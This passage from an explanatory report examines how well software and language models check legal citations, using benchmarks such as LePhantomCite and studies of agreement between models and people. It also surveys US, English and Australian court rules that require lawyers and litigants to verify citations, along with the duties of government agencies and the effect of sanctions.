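Software can compare most names and numbers mechanically. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested scientific references, and exact or near-exact matching was enough to check 94.1% of the details, such as authors and years. A language model compared the rest, and its labels matched a person's for 80.4% of a sample. When they disagreed, the model was usually stricter.

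None of the five steps shows whether a decision is still good law. CourtListener, the free database that many checkers use, doesn't have this information, so a checker that relied only on it would miss that the abortion standard in the Lexis+ AI answer had been overruled.

### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues, whose experiment with eight generations of ChatGPT was described earlier, built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well software performs these steps. Of its 1,300 short texts, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are the model-written answers from *Large Legal Fictions* that the researchers had checked by hand, most of them false.

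| Error | Number | How the researchers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 158 | Made-up series of reports with random numbers | 133 S. Ct. 1017 became 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 |
| Mismatched name | 189 | Name or number of another real case | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 became *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 |
| Wrong pincite | 177 | An earlier page of the same opinion | Page 514 became 511 |
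| Altered quotation | 167 | Synonyms for one or two words | "carveouts" became "exclusions" |
| Misrepresented content | 416 | A holding rewritten by a language model, or a false summary | Powers under a District of Columbia statute became powers under the Eighth Amendment |

They made each of the first two changes throughout a brief, so that a checker couldn't spot the error by comparing mentions of the same case. Of the 4,499 citations, 1,107 (about 25%) contained an error.

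Liu and colleagues tested five models on 390 of the texts. Each model could take up to 30 steps per text, such as searching CourtListener or the web and reading opinions, and kept a running record of what it had confirmed. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which manages searches in its own way. In the table below, recall is the share of errors that the checker flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

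| Checker | Recall | Precision | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% |

Search made a large difference to what GPT-5 found. Without it, recall was 58.2%, while precision was only slightly lower, at 36.9%.

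The percentages are consistent with a test set of 314 errors. GPT-5 found about 265 of them and raised roughly 385 false alarms, or about one per text, although the typical text cites only two cases. Claude Code found about 197 and raised about 62 false alarms, or one for every six texts.

#### Which errors the checkers miss

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
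| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |

Wrong pincites make up about half of the errors that GPT-5 missed. One major reason is that free copies of opinions often omit the page numbers that commercial publishers add. About 20% of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text at all. In one run, GPT-5 confirmed two quotations from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a Supreme Court decision, but the free copy had no page markers. GPT-5 was still searching for the pages at step 28 and left the pincite unresolved.

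Better models alone won't fix this, but other misses came from poor organization. Of the errors GPT-5 missed, it ran out of steps before checking 37%, often after repeating a failed search. Another 31% of its misses came from problems such as stopping early or giving its answer in the wrong format. These problems would probably be worse in a full brief. The longest one Liu and colleagues collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

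The perfect scores for nonexistent cases probably overstate how well the software detects them. The planted citations name report series that don't exist, while the citations chatbots invent usually name real ones. But a quotation with one word replaced by a synonym is harder to catch than a sentence a chatbot made up entirely. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since the test, so current checkers may do better.

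#### Errors that people had made

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms turned out to be correct. Liu and colleagues had assumed that the original briefs were accurate, but when they reviewed the flags they found 17 errors by the lawyers. Most were slips such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, or 216 F.3d 659 for 276 F.3d 659. A few quotations also differed from the opinions. The researchers added these errors to the answer key.

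For a few citations, the researchers found nothing in Westlaw but weren't confident that the case did not exist. They gave a checker credit for flagging these citations and no penalty for passing them. The 17 errors can't be used to calculate a human error rate, because the researchers reviewed only what GPT-5 had flagged, and only for some types of error.

### When the database is incomplete

The test texts included 132 real citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%.

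The better checkers consulted other sources before judging a citation. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, which has only a Westlaw number, GPT-5 found a federal court opinion that cited the case with the same number, and accepted the citation. Claude Code often searched for the text of the cited opinion instead, which avoids many false alarms but leaves the number unchecked.

GPT-5 flagged only 33 of the 132 missing cases, so they seem to explain less than a tenth of its false alarms. Many of the other false alarms probably involve pincites, for which the checker lacked page numbers, or holdings, which required judgment.

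However, if a checker treats a missing entry as proof of fabrication, its result can depend entirely on the database. Ovcharov, whose index of Ukrainian statutes lacked 54 real provisions, measured this effect. He looked up the statutes cited in 400 answers from four models, using two versions of the index made about ten weeks apart. The first version held about 467,000 citations from court decisions, and the second held 331 million.

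Depending on the model, 15–21% of the citations looked false with the smaller index, but only 0.1–1.1% of the same citations looked false with the larger one. The ranking of the models also changed, although the differences between them were too small to be statistically reliable with either index.

One answer about customs violations cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which make up the chapter on that subject. The smaller index contained none of these articles, so the answer scored zero.

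To confirm that coverage caused the difference, Ovcharov simulated smaller indexes by drawing citations at random from the large one. If court decisions cite a provision *k* times and the index captures each citation with probability *p*, the provision appears in the index with probability

$$
1-(1-p)^k
$$

The smaller index held about 0.15% as many citations as the larger one. At that rate, a provision that courts have cited 5,000 times is almost certain to appear, but one they have cited 100 times has only a 14% chance. The simulation predicted the smaller index's scores to within about 2 percentage points. In the simulation, the index needed nearly 10 million citations, about 20 times as many as it had, before every model's score came within 5 points of its final value.

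A checker whose database lacks many sources therefore mostly measures how obscure a writer's citations are. This would especially penalize newer models, which cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. A reported rate of false citations is also hard to interpret unless the researchers manually checked the citations the software couldn't find, as Liu and colleagues did in Westlaw.

### Judging support with the opinion in hand

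LePhantomCite involves both finding the opinion and understanding it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested only understanding. They gave each of seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and one claim about it, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

The claims imitate parentheticals, the short explanations that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A language model wrote 849 accurate claims about 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025. It then distorted them, for example by reversing the outcome, crediting the majority's view to a dissent, or adding a precedent that the court never mentioned. Of the resulting 3,396 claims, half contradict the decision and a quarter have no basis in it.

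Gemini 3 Flash labeled 97% of the claims correctly, five other models reached at least 90%, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 81%. These high scores suggest that finding a usable copy of the opinion is a large part of the difficulty in LePhantomCite. But Gemini 3 Flash helped prepare the data, which may have given it an advantage. The claims may also be easier to classify than claims from real briefs because a model wrote them.

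| What the claim really was | Labeled supported | Labeled contradicted | Labeled not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Contradicted | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Not found | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

Across the seven models, a claim with no basis in the decision was more than three times as likely to pass as one that the decision contradicted. A model can detect a contradiction by comparing the claim with a single sentence, but it has to check the whole decision to establish that something is absent. Gemini 3 Flash passed 3.7% of the claims with no basis, while Llama passed 48.8%. The hardest of these claims to catch were those that added a precedent the court had not cited.

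That is the worse weakness for a citation checker. The citation of *Blackwell v. Eskin* described earlier was this kind of error.

Some of the recorded errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cited only the section of the traffic law that defines this offense, so Demir and Canbaz labeled the claim "not found", while most models accepted it. A New York lawyer would probably accept it too. The models had used outside knowledge of the law, which was correct here, but a checker that relies on such knowledge could also approve a true statement of law that cites the wrong case.

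### How often models and people agree

Most of the error rates for general systems depend on a language model's judgments of support, so they are only as reliable as those judgments. The largest comparison with human judges comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained assessors on about 11,000 pairs from 45 systems, each pair consisting of a sentence and the first passage it cited. GPT-4o and the assessors labelled each pair as full, partial or no support.

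When the assessors chose labels without seeing GPT-4o's, the two matched 56% of the time. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. On a second set of questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. Some of the increase may be because people tend to go along with a label they have already seen.

Two judges who choose labels at random will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

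$$
\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}
$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the from-scratch labels, chance would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33.

The assessors were not always right. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements without using GPT-4o's labels. On the pairs that assessors had labeled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage, and others seemed to have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence or giving partial credit to a passage that only shared its theme.

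GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, because many individual errors cancel out in an average. GPT-4o is therefore useful for comparing systems, but less useful to a lawyer who needs to check one particular citation. The next year's evaluation, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), kept the three labels but replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B. In Demir and Canbaz's test, GPT-OSS 120B accepted 13.4% of the claims that had no basis in the decision.

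#### Later comparisons

Some later tests found much better agreement. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 70 judgments by a DeepSeek model about clinical quotations. One person agreed with the model on 91% of them and the other on 89%, and the two people agreed with each other on 91%. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal research reports, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which covers AI search, also report high agreement.

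Other studies found less agreement between software and people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. When they disagreed about whether a claim was fully supported, the model was more lenient 85% of the time. *GANDR* (2026) tested a tool that audits legal answers and sorts claims into four categories. The tool's labels matched those of two people with legal training only 46% of the time, although the two people agreed with each other 88.5% of the time. The tool and the people often agreed that a claim lacked support but categorized the problem differently.

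Newer AI judges also differ from one another. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator considered supported, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient.

| Test | Automatic judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GANDR* | legal audit tool | 46% | 0.28 |
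| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 56% | about 0.33 |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | language model | 75% | not given |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | three models from late 2025 | 80–90% | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89–91% | 0.81–0.86 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | language model | not given | 0.82 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o-mini | not given | 0.79–0.88 |

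GPT-4o-mini has a higher kappa than GPT-4o despite being a smaller and weaker model, so test design evidently matters a great deal. *Verified Misguidance* compared its judge with the majority view of three people, which removes many careless human labels, while TREC used one assessor at a time. Short, clear claims also make agreement easier. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* found that agreement rose from 75% to 81% after it excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

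Careful people agree with each other on roughly 90% of judgments in these tests. Software that disagrees with a lawyer on one citation in ten may therefore do no worse than a second lawyer.

#### Asking a second model

Two models should catch more bad citations than one if they make different mistakes. Demir and Canbaz tested seven models and found 290 claims that at least three of them got wrong, but only eight that all seven got wrong.

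Demir tried this with newer models on the multiple-choice questions about holdings described earlier, some of which had no correct holding among the options. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of the questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, gave the same one, that share fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions that needed human review even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

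The gain will be smaller if both models tend to make the same mistakes. When Thakur and colleagues gave their 537 disputed pairs to Llama 3.1 405B, it agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who judge separately.

### Commercial checkers

*Fighting Hallucinations*, an *ABA Journal* column by Black, describes seven products for lawyers. Some look only for invented or invalid cases. CiteSentinel, for instance, checks whether the cases in a brief are valid, from $19.99 per document. Others are meant to find more kinds of error. BriefCatch RealityCheck combines database lookups with AI analysis to also find misquotations, inaccurate holdings and subtle mischaracterizations.

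Black gives no accuracy figures for these products, and no one appears to have published an independent test of them. She advises buyers to find out which case databases a product uses. LawDroid CiteCheck AI uses public ones such as CourtListener, so it will probably fail to find some real cases that only Westlaw or Lexis carries.

The research tools whose citations these checkers are supposed to verify may have improved. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the 2024 Stanford test outdated and argues that today's products are far more accurate. That is plausible, but the newer tests described above don't settle it.

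### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good checker raises mostly false alarms when bad citations are rare. Suppose a checker catches 84% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. These numbers are invented, though the first is close to GPT-5's recall. The table shows the results for 1,000 citations.

| | 20 are bad | 250 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations caught | 17 | 210 |
| Bad citations missed | 3 | 40 |
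| False alarms | 98 | 75 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 74% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. The difference is that the first set contains 980 good citations, and 10% of 980 is far more than 84% of 20. In general, if a share *b* of citations is bad, and the checker catches a share *r* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, then

$$
\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}
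$$

The precision figures from LePhantomCite therefore apply only to documents where about a quarter of the citations are bad, as in the benchmark. They imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged very roughly 40% of the good citations and Claude Code about 6%. These rates are approximate because a checker could flag a citation and its quotation separately.

If 20 of 1,000 citations were bad, GPT-5 would catch 17 of them and raise about 390 false alarms, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. Claude Code would catch about 13 and raise about 63 false alarms, so about 17% of its flags would be correct. A lawyer who has dismissed twenty false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next flag, even if it is correct.

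Citations that pass a checker are also less reliable when a larger share of all the citations is bad. In the invented example with 20 bad citations, 3 of the 885 unflagged ones are bad, or about 0.4%. With 250 bad citations, 40 of the 715 unflagged ones are bad, or almost 6%. A 40-citation draft with that larger share of bad citations would still contain one or two after its author fixed everything the checker caught.

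## Who is obliged to check

When software misses a bad citation in a court document, the person who signed the document is accountable, not the software. Court rules differ on whether that person must confirm that the source exists, that the quotation is accurate, or that the source supports the claim. Often no one is accountable in this way for the citations in a government document.

### Rule 11

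Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers filed in civil cases in US federal trial courts. Anyone who presents a paper, with or without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. The filer must first make an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances.

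Rule 11 doesn't mention citations, but courts have not been receptive to the reading that a brief can comply while citing an invented case, provided it states the law correctly and existing law supports its argument. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that the rule requires lawyers at least to read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid.

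Other appeals courts have said explicitly that the source must also support the claim. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Sixth Circuit's statement in *Farris* that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions they submit to courts". In a Tenth Circuit case reported by Colorado Politics (2026), a lawyer had asked ChatGPT for a case to support an argument and cited what it gave her. The judges called her reckless for not confirming that the cases existed and supported the points she cited them for. They ordered her to pay the other side $1,000 and sent the order to the regulators who license her.

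If an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the filer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A judge who raises the problem without a request from the opponent does not have to allow that time, but some courts then require proof of bad faith, which is why Judge Castel looked for it in *Mata*. Any sanction must be limited to what is needed to deter similar conduct.

### How much checking the American Bar Association expects

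The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) explains how its model ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own rules, but it gives the most detailed answer on how much checking is required, which depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not reread them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. The opinion also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it.

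Both allowances are a little generous. Thirty correct summaries in a row rule out only error rates above about 10%, and the legal tools in the Stanford test made frequent errors.

The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting anything to a court, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misstated law and missing authorities that control the case. The sliding scale therefore matters mainly for work that isn't submitted to a court.

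### The state rules of 2026

Florida acted first among the three largest states. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida amended Rule 2.515, which governs signatures on court filings (No. SC2026-0673). Since June 15, anyone who signs a court filing in the state, including people without lawyers, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

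The same rule has long required signers to have good grounds for a document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause has no such qualification. A lawyer misled by a reputable publisher, as happened in *Gharavi v. Google*, would apparently have made a false representation in Florida, although the judge could decline to punish it. The court did not define "accurately cited". The phrase must require the correct name and number, and probably an accurate quotation. It is open to argument whether it also requires the case to support the sentence that cites it.

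Texas has proposed more specific wording. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers would represent that they have verified the filing's accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". On appeal, this would extend to citations of the trial record, so it would cover errors like the made-up police testimony in the New Mexico murder appeal. The proposal is much milder than a ban on AI in legal proceedings, which the state had considered a year earlier. Chief Justice Jimmy Blacklock told a reporter in June 2025 that a ban was "on the table", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Chief Justice Open to Banning AI Across State Courts* (2025).

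The Texas draft covers holdings, so it applies when a filing cites a real case for a ruling that the case never made. A comment on the draft excludes disputes over how to interpret or apply existing authorities. That exclusion is sensible, since lawyers stretch precedents all the time and judges expect it, but opponents will argue about where a stretched holding becomes a fabricated one. Under the draft, judges would have to presume good faith and either try lesser penalties before dismissing a case or explain why those would not be enough.

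The Texas court expected the change to take effect on October 1, 2026. Its list of orders, *Rules Advisories*, showed no final approval as of September 4, and in October Demir still described the change as a proposal.

#### California's statute

California's Senate Bill 574, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires lawyers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify its output, correct errors, and disclose the use to the court for every document they submit. It also bars them from delegating the practice of law to AI. The bill passed both chambers unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk*. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

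A second part amends California's version of Rule 11. No paper filed in court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. The legislature did not define "verified". An earlier draft required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide* reports that an Assembly committee deleted "read" in August. A lawyer could now argue that looking up the citation in Westlaw is enough.

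The law firm Farella Braun + Martel objected to the word "personally". It prevents the responsible lawyer from leaving the check to a junior colleague, so clients may pay more. Erin Fraser, a California lawyer who favors AI, objected to the ban on delegation, because state courts have never settled what "the practice of law" includes, and a broad reading could cover research and drafting. The Governor of California's press release, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the ban more narrowly, as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", but judges will apply the wording of the statute.

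The penalties have two weaknesses. First, a California lawyer who withdraws or corrects a filing within 21 days avoids sanctions under this section, even when the judge raises the problem. A lawyer could therefore file an unchecked brief and correct it only if someone complains. The second weakness appears to be a drafting error. The old law protected clients from fines for their lawyers' legally baseless arguments, which it identified by paragraph number. While the bill was pending, ComplexDiscovery noticed that it gave that number to the new citation rule. The legislature did not fix this, so on its face the statute now protects clients from fines for unverified citations but not for baseless arguments.

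The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would go further by adding a comment on the duty of candor that requires lawyers to ensure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The last phrase covers citations that do not support their claims. A second round of public comment closed in August, and the change still needs the state supreme court's approval.

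#### Human verification

Two other courts adopted rules around midyear or later. Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify citations and evidence produced by AI, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November, the Tenth Circuit posted a rule requiring filers to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, the court can strike a document that violates the rule, treat the affected issue as waived, or dismiss the appeal. Running a brief through a commercial checker would not satisfy a human verification requirement, which seems right given how many errors those programs miss.

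### Whether filers should have to disclose AI use

Federal judges began issuing their own orders soon after *Mata*, and these vary widely. One order in the Eastern District of Texas, published by FindLaw, requires a certificate that discloses the use of AI and names each tool. A Colorado judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certification that a person has reviewed any AI-written language for accuracy and that all citations refer to "actual non-fictitious" authority. In a 2025 general order, the Southern District of Texas mostly reminds filers of Rule 11 and cautions them to check.

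In late 2023, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate in all its cases. According to Texas Lawbook, filers would have certified either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis", for accuracy. A critic writing in Texas Lawbook called the certificate largely redundant and predicted side disputes about it.

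In June 2024, after considering the comments, the court decided not to adopt a special rule "at this time". It reminded filers that existing rules already required them to check their briefs for truthfulness and accuracy, and said that "I used AI" would be no excuse. The court later showed in *Fletcher* that it could punish a filer for a false brief without requiring a certificate.

Florida's supreme court went further and prohibited its lower courts from requiring disclosure or certification of AI use. Several had imposed such requirements, and the court thought the resulting "patchwork" burdened people who file in more than one place. It considered the new representation about authorities sufficient to replace them.

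Disclosure has some value. A judge's clerk can use it to decide which briefs to examine more closely, and having to sign a certificate may prompt a lawyer to check. Researchers could also use it to count the filings prepared with help from AI.

But disclosure becomes a weaker signal as AI use spreads. If nine briefs in ten carry a disclosure, a clerk who checks only those saves a tenth of the work. Some filers may not know what to disclose. The English prosecutor's invented precedent, for example, apparently came from an answer displayed by a search engine. Others can lie, as the lawyer in *Fletcher* did when the judges asked. A disclosure rule also doesn't cover citations that a person invented or copied from someone else's brief. A verification rule covers all of these cases, and the reader of a brief needs the citations to be right whoever wrote them. California's decision to require both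 will at least show whether disclosure adds anything.

### England and Wales

The leading English case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a claim against a Qatari bank. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. In the bank case, 18 of 45 citations were to nonexistent cases, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research.

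The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on it. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research, so doing so was no excuse in the second case. The court listed its powers, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but referred her to her regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings.

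*Ayinde* also extends responsibility beyond the person who signs. The judges said that guidance alone had not been enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make lawyers comply. They said the court would ask in future cases whether those leaders had done so.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, then examined whether new rules were needed. In an interim report in early 2026, its working group proposed no general duty to disclose AI use in pleadings and written arguments, provided that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. It proposed stricter rules for evidence, under which lawyers would have to declare that AI had not generated or reworded a trial witness's statement, and experts would have to explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks. The distinction makes sense because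 a judge can look up a cited case but has no way to check what a witness would have said without AI.

### New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, has a practice note on generative AI that took effect in February 2025. The note generally bans using generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements. Authors may use it for written arguments, but they must verify in the document that every citation exists, is accurate, and is relevant to the case. They may not rely solely on another AI tool to do this.

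That last condition predates the Tenth Circuit's similar condition by more than a year. It addresses what went wrong in *Mata*, where ChatGPT supplied both the citations and the text that supposedly confirmed them. It still allows using a checker for a first pass.

| Rule | Who must comply | Source exists | Quotation is accurate | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, as courts apply it | all filers | yes | yes | yes, after reasonable inquiry |
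| Florida | all signers | yes | probably | unclear |
| Texas (proposed) | all signers | yes | no fabricated quotations | no fabricated holdings |
| California statute | lawyers | yes | unclear | unclear |
| California State Bar (proposed) | lawyers | yes | yes | yes |
| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | all filers | yes | yes | unclear |
| *Ayinde* | lawyers relying on AI research | yes | yes | implied |
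| New South Wales | authors using AI | yes | yes | must be relevant |

Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. A filer could comply with the narrowest reading of several of these rules by checking only that every case exists, and still make this mistake.

### Government agencies

An agency's duties are looser. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs US rulemaking, an agency must explain the basis and purpose of a final rule, and a court can set the rule aside if the reasoning is arbitrary. This duty, which the Supreme Court applied in *State Farm*, concerns the reasoning as a whole, so a false footnote is not in itself a violation. Judges also disregard errors that made no difference. A false citation is therefore a legal problem for the agency mainly when it is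 decisive, and only if someone the rule harms sues. A report that changes nobody's legal rights usually can't be challenged in court.

The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, comes closer to a duty to check. Guidelines that the White House budget office issued in 2002 require agencies to publish accurate, reliable and unbiased information and to review it before release. A citation to a nonexistent study clearly fails that standard. But the agency usually enforces the standard itself. Anyone affected can request a correction, and the same agency decides both the request and any appeal. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act gives the public no legal right to accurate information, so someone whose request is refused is unlikely to win in court.

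The request process is also slow. In 2019, the budget office asked agencies to answer requests within 120 days. If someone had sent a request about the HHS funding notices on the day they appeared, HHS could have taken until late October 2026 to answer. It planned to award the money before then, on September 30.

Neither of two recent guidance documents on government AI makes a particular person responsible for opening the sources that a report cites. The budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Using a chatbot to find references for a report would rarely count as high-impact. The memorandum also requires agencies to write their own policies on generative AI. Under the UK government's *AI Playbook*, from February 2025, officials should keep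 meaningful human control.

Regulatory documents and government reports differ from briefs mainly in that no individual faces a fine or a disciplinary hearing if a citation is false. Documents in the *Federal Register*, where US agencies publish their rules, carry an official's name and title, but that official does not certify the footnotes. Many reports appear in the name of a commission or department.

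No one outside an agency is obliged to check its citations either. In a court case, the opposing lawyer owes the client competent work, which normally includes reading the cases cited in the other side's brief. People who comment on a proposed rule have no such duty, and most reports don't go out for comment. Once an agency is sued, the stricter rules do apply to its briefs, because its lawyers sign them under Rule 11 like anyone else. HHS's lawyers therefore had a duty to check the citations in their briefs, but nobody had an equivalent personal duty to check the notices they were defending.

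An agency could remove much of this difference without new legislation by naming an official to certify, before publication, that someone has opened each decisive source and confirmed that it supports the claim it is cited for.

### Self-represented litigants

People without lawyers account for about 60% of the recorded US cases. Rule 11 and the new rules in Florida, Connecticut and the Tenth Circuit apply to both them and lawyers. California's citation rule mentions only attorneys, so it apparently doesn't apply to people without lawyers, though they still certify that their legal arguments have a basis.

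Courts have sometimes been harsh with litigants who had no lawyer. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (December 2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2025) rejected a worker's appeal in an employment case and, as an alternative ground, dismissed it as a sanction for misusing AI. According to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*, the worker had no lawyer and had cited eleven nonexistent decisions. In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, a Colorado case listed by Ropes & Gray, self-represented plaintiffs argued that they had acted in good faith, but the judge found a violation of Rule 11.

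One argument for gentler treatment is that these litigants are less able to check citations. Many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and the free databases they can search lack some real cases. They also lack the training to judge whether a decision supports an argument. Another argument is that a $3,000 fine is a heavier burden for a parent of three who cannot afford the filing fee than for a law firm. Courts can take these differences into account under Rule 11, which requires only an inquiry that was reasonable under the circumstances.

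But an opponent spends just as much searching for an invented case whether a lawyer or a self-represented litigant cited it, and sometimes the opponent has no lawyer either. The Eastern District of Texas originally required only self-represented litigants to verify AI output. It extended the rule to everyone in October 2025 after seeing more bad filings, as Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* explains. Going to the opposite extreme and exempting self-represented litigants would be odd, since they are responsible for most of the known cases of invented citations.

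A fair compromise would treat citing a case that does not exist differently from citing a real case that does not support the claim. When self-represented litigants first file, a court can tell them in plain language not to cite a case they have not been able to open. Anyone can follow that instruction, though it would keep these litigants from using some good authorities that are behind a paywall. A judge could then warn first offenders and let them correct the filing, and fine only those who do it again. A penalty makes little sense when a litigant has read a real case and misunderstood it.

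### Whether sanctions change behavior

No study has isolated the effect of sanctions on false citations. Demir writes that cases "keep growing" despite fees, fines and referrals to the bar, while Charlotin reports a decline during 2026. Both can be right, as the quarterly counts showed. According to Henderson, Charlotin attributes the decline partly to greater awareness of hallucinations. Some of that awareness presumably comes from news about sanctioned lawyers, so penalties may have helped indirectly.

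Individual cases give reasons for doubt. The brief in *Fletcher* was written to appeal a penalty for poor research. The Tenth Circuit warned two more litigants within four months of dismissing the *Moore* appeal, one in *Dodds v. Bridges* (2026) and the other in a decision of March 2026. But litigants often write briefs many months before a decision, so these two may not have known about *Moore* when they wrote theirs.

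Simple arithmetic suggests why fines alone might not deter a careless lawyer. Let *C* be the cost of checking a brief, *q* the chance that an unchecked brief contains a false citation, *c* the chance that a court then imposes a fine, and *S* the size of the fine. On money alone, checking pays only if

$$
q \times c \times S > C
$$

Suppose checking a brief's citations takes three hours at $300 an hour, half of unchecked briefs contain a false citation, and courts fine one in ten of those. At the median recorded fine of $3,000, the expected fine for an unchecked brief is $150, while checking costs $900. Checking would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $18,000. The inputs other than the median fine are invented, but moderate changes to them would not make checking cheaper.

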